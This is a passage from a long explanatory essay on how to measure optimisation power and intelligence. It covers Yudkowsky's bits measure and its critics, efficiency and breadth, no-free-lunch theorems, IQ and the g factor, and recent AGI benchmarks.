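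Listing extra outcomes can inflate a score too. Suppose someone ranks a world that obeys the laws of physics above any world that breaks them, then lists a billion ways to break them. If the baseline treats all these worlds as equally likely, a rock that does nothing scores about 30 bits. It scores zero if the baseline gives the impossible worlds no probability.

The critics' deeper worry was that probabilities describe what an observer knows, whereas optimisation should be a fact about the world. *Probability Infects Concepts It Touches* gives the example of Tesla and SpaceX, whose success would not have surprised a good enough predictor. By the same reasoning, an engineer who fully understands a tidying robot is not surprised when it leaves a room tidy, so the robot might seem to have optimised nothing.

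One reply on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explained that the bits don't vanish when the engineer understands the robot, because the baseline is the engineer's belief about the room without it. If the room would end up tidy by itself only one time in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it, however well the engineer understands the robot. A later reply in the same discussion proposed a controlled experiment for people who object to hypothetical baselines, which was to make the same mess twice and put the robot in the room only one of those times.

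Such an experiment measures low scores well but can't measure very high ones. If a room left alone stays untidy in each of 1,000 trials, the robot's score is probably about 10 bits or more, but the trials can't show whether it is 11 or 50.

### Forgetting the agent

The baseline should describe what would happen without the agent. This is simple if the agent is a robot that can be taken out of a room, but harder if the baseline is someone's beliefs, which may already take the agent into account. Abram Demski explained the difficulty in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he trusts the driver, so he believes that the car will get to the airport whichever way it turns. A baseline of random turns, though it seems natural, would leave out this belief. If the baseline is his actual beliefs,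 arriving is almost certain and scores close to zero.

To get a useful baseline, Yudkowsky has to forget that the driver is competent but keep the rest of his beliefs about the car and the city. Demski accepted that this is often easy in a particular case, but he suspected that a general procedure would need some way of detecting agents to determine what to forget. If so, we can use the formula to check how well a known agent is doing, but not to find agents.

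Alex Altair, a researcher who works on the theory of optimisation, defended the baseline in the comments. He said people do this kind of forgetting all the time, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done. He also suggested averaging over every possible course of events, which would make any one agent's influence negligible. Demski agreed that people can do this kind of forgetting but doubted that a mathematical version could do without an agent detector. Altair's two suggestions can give very different scores. A typical driver who knew the city would also reach the airport, so the friend earns almost no bits by the first standard.

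Demski's own proposal avoids the artificial baseline. Alice regards Bob as optimising for a goal if she would make the same choice as Bob, given that she had that goal and knew what he chose. She can use her actual beliefs, including everything she knows about Bob. However, this test gives a yes or no instead of a quantity. In this simple form, it also means that a strong chess player who could improve on a beginner's moves does not count the beginner as an agent.

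Demski hoped to rank agents by whose choice Alice would still follow after hearing another agent's, but a reader found a case where these comparisons don't produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Alice has to guess the result of a coin flip. Yves is right three times in four, Zoe is right 99 times in 100, and Xavier says only whether Zoe is wrong. Alice follows Yves over Xavier, who on his own tells her nothing about the coin, and she follows Zoe over Yves. But she does not always follow Zoe over Xavier, because he sometimes tells her that Zoe is wrong.

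### What a ranking loses

Even with an agreed baseline, a measure that uses only the ranking of outcomes can favour a bad gamble, as in the earlier choice between a comfortable life and a risk of death. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by chance and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees a utility of 3 scores 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least that good. A coin flip between utilities of 0 and 4 scores an average of 0.79 bits, but its expected utility is only 2.

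Chance has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. The coin flip averages more bits than chance but has a lower expected utility, while the guaranteed 3 has fewer bits than chance but a higher expected utility.

The score can also jump when the utilities barely change. If the utility of the worst outcome gradually rises from 0 to 3, the guaranteed 3 still scores 0.58 bits until the two are equal. The score then drops to zero, because every outcome is at least as good as the guaranteed 3.

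More bits can also bring very little benefit. *How to measure optimisation power* opens with the objection that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is 10,000 bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. Some replies correctly attributed this to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions achieve 99 per cent of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and further optimisation can add at most the last 1 per cent. We therefore can't tell how much an optimiser will change the world if we know only its bits.

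A natural remedy, which Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is to weight the outcomes by utility. They measured each outcome's utility relative to the worst one, then calculated the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In the example, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits.

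An impossible outcome shouldn't affect the measurement, but it can change the score under MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula. If someone adds an outcome with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero, the best outcome's score rises to 1.58 bits. Such an addition moves the score back towards Yudkowsky's original score, though MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought it could make the score as low as anyone liked.

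### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon's information theory had done for communication, which was to turn a vague idea into a quantity with useful properties of its own. In August 2023 they set out six formal requirements for a measure that takes a utility function and compares an action with the baseline:

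1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility also leaves it unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

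The requirements about multiplying and adding exist because utilities, like temperatures, have no natural unit or zero point. The last requirement holds only if each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. Shannon's theory works this way, since each message carries some amount of information and entropy is the average amount. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also had an informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should tell us something that is hard to see from the utility function itself.

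Their Proposition 1 shows that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is the expected value of the original utility function with a new unit and zero point. In the proof, the sixth requirement gives each outcome its own score, and the fifth ensures that these scores rank every gamble in the same order as the original utilities. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the scores and the utilities can differ only in their unit and zero point. The fourth requirement sets the zero at the baseline's expected utility, so only the unit remains free.

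One measure that meets the formal requirements is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. However, this is just expected utility in other units.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called this moderately strong evidence that no measure could meet the six requirements and also be interesting. It isn't a proof, because the unit can depend on the baseline and the utilities in complicated ways, and some choice of unit might reveal something new. A commenter on their earlier post had suggested using the standard deviation of utility under the baseline as the unit. That measure shows how large a gain is compared with chance variation, but it no longer shows how rare the result is.

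Yudkowsky's measure meets only the second, third and sixth requirements. That is a flaw only if the other requirements are reasonable, and one reader disputed that they are. For someone who wants money, a menial job may pay better than successfully robbing a person at gunpoint, even if the robbery is harder. The fifth requirement would then give the job the higher score. That requirement suits a measure of how much an action benefits the agent, but not a measure of how difficult the action was.

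### Alternative measures and their costs

The table applies several measures to the guaranteed 3 and the coin flip. All except Yudkowsky's give the guaranteed 3 a positive score and the coin flip a negative one, in line with their expected utilities.

| Measure | Guaranteed 3 | Coin flip between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (bits) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Gain divided by the gap between best and worst | 0.17 | −0.08 |
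| Gain in standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Garrabrant (bits) | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Wentworth (bits saved compared with the baseline) | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Altair, 2012 (gain as a fraction of the baseline) | 0.29 | −0.14 |

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed measuring the least disturbance to the baseline that would do as much good as the action did. His measure of disturbance is the KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a baseline p and a new distribution q, it is

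D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

The smallest change that achieves the guaranteed 3's expected utility of 3 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and its KL divergence from the baseline is 0.14 bits. Any further change the action made to the probabilities was not needed to reach that expected utility. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the score's magnitude is the size of the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to the baseline level.

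Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements but not the sixth, so it can't be computed by scoring single outcomes and averaging the scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compared this to having entropy without information. The measure also gives an infinite score for guaranteeing the best outcome, since D(p‖q) is infinite whenever something possible under p has zero probability under q. If p and q were reversed, a guaranteed 4 would score 1.58 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure.

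John Wentworth used description length, the number of bits it takes to record an outcome in an efficient code. He made each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. The best code for these probabilities uses about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits, so better outcomes have shorter descriptions. A guaranteed 3 needs 1.64 bits, and a coin flip between 0 and 4 needs 2.64 on average. This one-bit difference equals the difference in their expected utilities.

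*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a measure that counts each unit of expected utility as one bit always depends on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies the bits by ten, even though the agent's preferences are the same. A commenter suggested that the scale might have a real meaning for systems that choose better options more often but not always, since it would show how strongly they favour those options. Someone would still have to find the right scale for each system.

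Altair suggested in 2012 that optimisation is the rate at which expected utility rises, relative to its current size. For a single action, this is the gain divided by the size of the baseline's expected utility. The choice of units does not affect this ratio, but the choice of zero point does. Adding 7 to all three utilities leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but cuts the score for the guaranteed 3 from 0.29 to 0.07.

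Altair later returned to rankings in *Draft: The Optimization Toolbox* (2023), which builds on a measure much like Yudkowsky's of how far up the ordering a state is, in bits. He argued that optimisation is just movement up an ordering, and that only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between uncertain prospects. Natural selection never has to make such a choice, since mutations arise and some die out.

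*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that this makes rankings of little use in realistic settings, where most results are uncertain. A ranking of states also doesn't show how to compare whole histories, such as one that gets worse before it improves. Altair's bits can supply the missing numbers, which an observer can average over the possible outcomes and add up over time. But the best agent is then the one with the largest expected total, as in ordinary reward maximisation. Altair answered the point about histories by judging only the final state. He said that if an agent cares about what happened along the way, its memories are part of that state.

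## Adding efficiency and breadth to reach a definition of intelligence

With unlimited time, a program that tries every possibility in turn will find the best one and get the highest score the search space allows. For the eight-letter password, it tries aaaaaaaa, then aaaaaaab, and so on until it hits the right string and scores the full 37.6 bits. Given long enough, it would also find a 1,000-bit proof. Few people would call such a program intelligent, so Yudkowsky's definition also requires using few resources and working across many domains. In October 2008 he named this combination "efficient cross-domain optimization".

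Natural selection is broad but not efficient. It works on anything that affects reproduction, through any chain of causes, and it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it can test a variant only in living organisms, whereas an engineer can reject a whole class of designs after a moment's thought. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argues that human engineers would far outdo biology if they too had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Yudkowsky described evolution as design with an intelligence of zero. When some people objected that evolution must be efficient because it produced humans, he replied that a maker need not share the abilities of what it makes, since Deep Blue's programmers could not play chess at its level.

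Deep Blue has the opposite fault, because it could do nothing except play chess. Similarly, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky also wanted breadth because real problems aren't confined to the rules of a game. Outside a tournament, someone who needs to stop an opponent can take the queen off the board, but that would earn no credit on a test of chess skill.

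### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used to produce it. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* explains that a gift of ten billion dollars would let someone achieve far more goals in far more places, but would not make that person more intelligent. Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought this treated the machine's resources as if they were achievements.

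One reader replied that the definition doesn't need to mention efficiency, because a preference ordering can already rank solutions that use fewer resources above those that use more. That works only if the optimiser's ordering takes resource use into account. A program whose preferences depend only on finding the password, however long it takes, would still get the maximum score for exhaustive search.

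Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. He wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. For a program that looks for proofs, the inputs might be computing time, memory and a library of known theorems. The function would give the benefit of adding a little more of each input, and that benefit can be large at first and small later.

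Yudkowsky agreed that the division was naive and gave the example of two minds with the same task and preferences. One gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations, and the other gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably the better design.

A comparison with blind search supports him. Suppose each operation is one random guess. The best of a trillion guesses typically scores about 40 bits, so the first mind could have done this by guessing at random. Doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit, so random guessing would get the second mind to about 41 bits. It reached 80, a result about 550 billion times rarer.

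Division also favors giving up early. A single random guess in a large search space averages 1.44 bits, while a trillion guesses average about 40 trillionths of a bit each. By this ratio, someone who stops after one guess is more than 30 billion times as intelligent as someone who makes a trillion guesses using the same method.

Yudkowsky doubted that a production function would solve the problem. Economists usually measure interchangeable things, such as tonnes of steel, but the products of thought are rarely interchangeable. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and nobody can say how much of a resource an essay uses up when its writer draws on a thousand memories. Market prices could put everything in one unit, but traders set those prices, and foolish traders will set them badly. Hanson also accepted that it is hard to group tasks and inputs sensibly and to decide which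 inputs count as intelligence.

Yudkowsky eventually conceded that he might have only a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked. A commenter pointed out that the minds with 40 and 80 bits can't be ranked until someone finds out what each would do with the other's budget. Running both at several budgets would give each mind a curve of bits against operations, which is a simple production function. A mind ranks above the other if its curve is higher at every budget, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. Hanson was therefore right about the ratio, but his alternative often won't give a single number either.

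### The same result at different costs

Efficiency is easiest to compare when the result is fixed. Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, made this comparison with the Soma Cube, a puzzle whose seven pieces form a 3 × 3 × 3 cube in 240 ways. Every program that solves it hits the same target in the same search space, so they all have the same optimisation power.

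They measured cost by the effective branching factor, b, which is roughly the number of options a program explores at each step. If N is the total number of positions it generates, then

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b⁶

Reducing b from 10 to 5, for example, cuts N from 1,111,111 to 19,531. The simplest program placed pieces at random and backed out of dead ends. Two changes saved the most work. One was to abandon any arrangement with an isolated hole of one or two cells, since every piece fills at least three. The other was to store "landmarks", partial arrangements that lead to many solutions, and jump straight to them.

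Finding the landmarks takes time before the program can start solving the puzzle. Kardeş and colleagues found that storing more of them lengthened this preparation and shortened the later search. Which program is most efficient therefore depends on how many times it will have to solve the puzzle and on whether preparation time is included. Whether to include preparation is also a question for Deep Blue, whose programmers did much of its work in advance, and for DENDRAL, which started with chemists' knowledge.

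### Measuring organisms against a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, a paper for the philosophy journal *Synthese*, define intelligence as search efficiency. Their measure is

K = log₁₀ (cost of a random walk / cost of the organism's search)

where both searches start in the same place, have the same moves available and end at the same goal. An organism that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means that its search is ten times cheaper. One point equals about 3.3 bits. This deals with exhaustive search. A program that tries every password once needs, on average, half as many attempts as one that guesses at random and may repeat itself, so its K is only 0.3.

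Their first case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its length. They estimate the time for a random walk as L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how quickly the cell wanders. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres a minute, the walk takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the amoeba's actual journey at about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster and K is about 2.2 to 2.3. Another standard formula, L²/(2D), halves the estimated time for the random walk and lowers K by 0.3. The random walker crawls just as well as the amoeba, so K measures only the benefit of steering.

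The second case is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. In water containing barium chloride, most of the worms lose their heads within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a change in one particular set of ten of these genes, and that 100,000 stem cells each try one set every 30 hours. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten. Trying them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, about 10²¹ times as long as the worms took, so K is about 21.

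They call this estimate very conservative, partly because the worm may have to adjust more than ten genes. But the experiment doesn't show that the number is as high as ten. The table gives their result first, then the same calculation with a different assumption each time.

| What tolerance requires | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| One particular set of ten genes | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
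| One particular set of five genes | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| One particular set of three genes | 112 years | 3.0 |
| Ten genes, but a cell can tell whether each change helps by itself | 30 hours | −1.5 |

In the last row, 100,000 cells choosing genes at random would almost certainly try all 2,700 in a single round. The worm then scores worse than chance because it also has to grow a head. K would also fall by one point for every tenfold increase in the number of gene sets that work.

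Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is "only as good as the null model" and argue that the measure has the advantage of making researchers state their assumptions. That is fair, but nearly all of the worm's score comes from those assumptions. The amoeba's score is much more reliable because biologists have measured how far the cells wander.

K also has the same problem with rare results that are easy to find. A trivial program that prints Toby Ord's string of 10 million matching bits has a K of about 3 million, far above the flatworm's.

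### Keeping capability and efficiency apart

Another way to avoid a misleading ratio is to report two numbers. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) separates capability from efficiency. Capability, or "adaptive reach", is a system's average chance of success across a chosen range of environments. Efficiency is the amount of useful information the system gains while learning, divided by the energy it dissipates. Information is useful if it helps the system predict or control something that matters for its goal.

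Djordjevic illustrates this with three agents. Each sees two bits. The first bit determines the right action, and the second is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule, another memorises all four combinations, and the third memorises only the irrelevant bit. Energy is measured in units of the minimum that physics allows for erasing one bit.

| Agent | Useful bits | Energy | Efficiency | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
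| Learns the rule | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Memorises every combination | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Memorises the irrelevant bit | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first two agents both have perfect scores in training but differ in reach, which Djordjevic estimated across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information.

Efficiency and reach together describe a trained system better than a single number, because a system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at that moment but may still be very capable. However, efficiency here covers only learning, and the formula for reach doesn't limit the resources a system uses when it acts. Exhaustive search could therefore still have excellent reach in any environment where it can check its answers before acting. To exclude it, we would have to measure reach under a fixed limit on those resources.

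### The falling price of a fixed score

AI companies' prices offer a practical measure of efficiency. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price of a given score falls by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI published their work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, in September 2026.

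One of the benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question. It hit the same target, and so showed the same optimisation power, for less than a seven-hundredth of the price. Yudkowsky's partial ordering therefore ranks the newer model higher on this task, without the need to calculate a ratio of bits to dollars.

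The rate varies with the task and with time. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. They fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better algorithms or chips. The figures cover only the price of running a model and leave out what its developer spent on training it. This is the same problem as preparation for the Soma Cube, on a much larger scale.

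The price buyers pay for a completed task may follow a different trend. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from the posted prices of many models. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that the price per token (a short piece of text) is falling, but found no clear fall in the price of a completed task. Reasoning models use many more tokens because they write out long chains of working before they answer. Zhu's findings are compatible with Roodman and Bye's result, because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, while buyers often choose a newer model that costs more to run.

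### Why no searcher is best everywhere

Breadth has a mathematical limit. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the first no-free-lunch theorem for search. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) summarises the theorem as saying that all search algorithms perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible objective function (a function that assigns a value to each item in the search space). The theorem applies to finite search spaces, gives every function equal weight and counts each item only the first time an algorithm examines it.

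For example, a search space could consist of three plots of land in a row, each of which either contains gold (1) or doesn't (0), making eight possible maps. Two prospectors can each dig two plots, and both start on the left. The first follows a neighbour rule, digging the middle plot next if she finds gold and the right plot if she doesn't. The second does the reverse. The table shows how many plots with gold each finds.

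| Map (left, middle, right) | Neighbour rule | Reverse rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals are equal because the first plot gives no information about the other two. Among the four maps with gold on the left, each of the other plots has gold in exactly half. The same is true of the four maps without gold on the left. If every map is equally likely, the plots a searcher has seen give it no information about the rest, however large the space is and whatever rule the searcher follows.

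Real gold tends to lie in seams, so suppose we exclude the two maps, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1, in which the middle plot differs from both its neighbours. Over the remaining six, the neighbour rule finds gold 7 times and the reverse rule 5 times. On the two excluded maps, the reverse rule finds gold 3 times and the neighbour rule once, so the rules tie over all eight maps.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all algorithms perform equally on average when some functions are excluded and the rest are equally likely. The remaining set must be closed under permutation, which means that rearranging the values of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. The six maps fail this test because they include 1 1 0 but not 1 0 1. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of maps that can be formed from the eight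 pass. The share becomes negligible in larger spaces, and Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people actually face are unlikely to form such a set.

Giving every function equal weight also means expecting an almost entirely random world. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, so a function chosen at random almost never has a pattern worth learning. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proposes giving equal weight to computer programs instead and letting the programs generate the functions. Short programs then produce simple, structured functions far more often than random ones, and some algorithms do better than others on average.

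Wolpert replied in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that order alone is not enough to choose an algorithm, because a searcher also needs grounds for believing that the world has the kind of order the algorithm exploits. If the prospectors' gold were always in alternate plots, for example, the world would be perfectly orderly, but the neighbour rule would be the worse choice. The paper adds that the algorithms tie again if we average over all the ways of weighting the functions instead of over the functions themselves.

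Wolpert's point is correct, but it doesn't make success in the actual world a matter of luck. Brains evolved in this world and people learn from it, so human minds draw on evidence about the kinds of order it contains. Yudkowsky had already accepted that no mind can optimise in all possible universes. He described the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", and said he could specify it more exactly if he could write out a person's prior beliefs.

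"General" can therefore only mean doing well across a wide range of the environments that an orderly world is likely to contain, including some the mind has never encountered. By this standard, a human is still more general than a bee, because a human can learn to do almost everything a bee does and much more. The standard is less helpful when each of two minds is better at something. Deep Blue outplays nearly everyone at chess and fails at everything else, so ranking a person above it requires deciding how much chess should count. A commenter asked Yudkowsky which set of domains he had in mind, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out using all of them. "Efficient cross-domain optimization" does not specify which domains to include or how much weight to give each.

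## Comparison with IQ and the general factor

Psychologists use the correlations between many people's scores on many tests to decide how much each ability counts towards general intelligence. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single variable, the general factor or g, explains this pattern.

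To estimate g, a statistician can look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation, r, that sum captures a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of tests in a set of ten has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 55 per cent of the variance in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for human tests at 40 to 60 per cent.

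The general factor, g, could account for a large share of the variation in test scores even if people had no single general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that g could come from overlap between the mental processes that tests use. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 25 of their 50 processes, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Ten such tests produce a factor that accounts for 55 per cent of the variation in scores, although none of the processes is general. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which is well established, from g as a cause of good performance, which researchers still dispute.

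The standard modern account, Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, places g at the top of a hierarchy. Below it are broad abilities, such as visual processing and working memory, and below those are many narrow ones. Two of the broad abilities are fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they build up through learning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) explains that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallised knowledge holds up for longer.

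### Ranks and bits

An IQ score is a rank within a human population. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people and converts their results to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, which puts someone in the top 2.3 per cent. The scale has no natural zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with 70. If everyone improved equally and the publisher rescaled the scores to a new sample, the average would still be 100.

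We can convert these ranks into bits by using a randomly chosen person as the baseline. An IQ of 100 then equals 1 bit, 130 is 5.5 bits and 145 is 9.5 bits. But these bits measure how rare the person is rather than their achievements. With about 8 billion people alive, the scale ends at roughly 33 bits, whereas the chess game described earlier scored 160.

Measuring optimisation power doesn't require a population, so even the only member of a species can have a score. The scale has a zero, which corresponds to the worst outcome, but someone has to choose a baseline and a preference ordering. An IQ test doesn't require choosing a baseline because it compares people with one another, and its designers set the preferences when they decide which answers are right.

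Yudkowsky rejected IQ as a definition because he wanted one that wasn't specific to humans. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* imagines the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane with the help of a "Fly-Q" test, which compares flyers with the average pigeon on traits such as wingspan and manoeuvrability. The test wouldn't help them fly, because they would need to measure lift and know how it depends on the machine's other properties.

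A psychometrician can reply that IQ tests work. Krakauer cites evidence that g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Nobody has shown that optimisation power predicts comparable life outcomes.

Yudkowsky replied that the predictive evidence covers only differences between humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. That is a fair limit on the evidence, but it doesn't make IQ a bad measure of people. A Fly-Q test that measured wingspan might pick the fastest racing pigeon very well, because pigeons have similar bodies and their wingspan may well correlate with speed. It would be useless for a helicopter, which has no wings. Whether we can learn anything about an AI from a human test therefore depends on whether the abilities that correlate in people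 also correlate in machines.

### Scoring AI on human abilities

Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that these scores don't establish human-level general intelligence. At best, solving IQ puzzles correlates with broader abilities in humans, and the correlation may not hold in another kind of mind.

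A broader set of tests reduces this problem. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, adapts human tests for each, and makes each ability worth 10 per cent of a total score. The tasks range from calculus to predicting what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete.

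| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
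| Total | 27% | 57% |

This supplies a list of domains and a weight for each, which "efficient cross-domain optimization" leaves out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* considers it a strength that the list was set before anyone scored the models, so a system can't pass by excelling only in domains chosen to favour it. The paper adds that covering many domains is not the same as coping with new conditions.

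The equal weights were chosen to reward breadth, whereas the weights for g come from correlations. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* objects that an average lets strong abilities hide missing ones. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent. If we instead multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root, that system would score zero, and so would GPT-4 and GPT-5.

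The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Neither model could score higher than GPT-5 for mathematics on this scale. Optimisation power has no such ceiling, so a proof that no human had found would count towards it.

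In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The total of 57 per cent is for GPT-5, a model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a different use of human tests in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They list ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. They argue that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, lack robust comparisons with humans. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, because several faculties lack good tests. Percentiles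 also share the main limit of IQ, since a system that beats everyone in the sample cannot score any higher.

### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI models' benchmark scores, treating each model as a test-taker. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an early example by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found one in 2024. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found another in scores on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer examined how the factor changed over time.

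| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

*One Capability or Many? (2026)* found that the general factor explained 79.4 per cent of the variance in a recent set of frontier models. All these figures are above the usual human range, but the comparison is rough because the studies use different statistical methods and using fewer tests inflates the share. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6, the share is 68 per cent with five tests and 62 per cent with twenty.

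Part of the factor comes from progress over time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Krakauer removed this trend by comparing each model with the score expected for its release date, which lowered the share from 90 to 77 per cent. The remaining factor could have several causes. Most models learn from much the same text, and companies work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

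Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline, and the 79.4 per cent in *One Capability or Many?* suggests that one factor still dominates.

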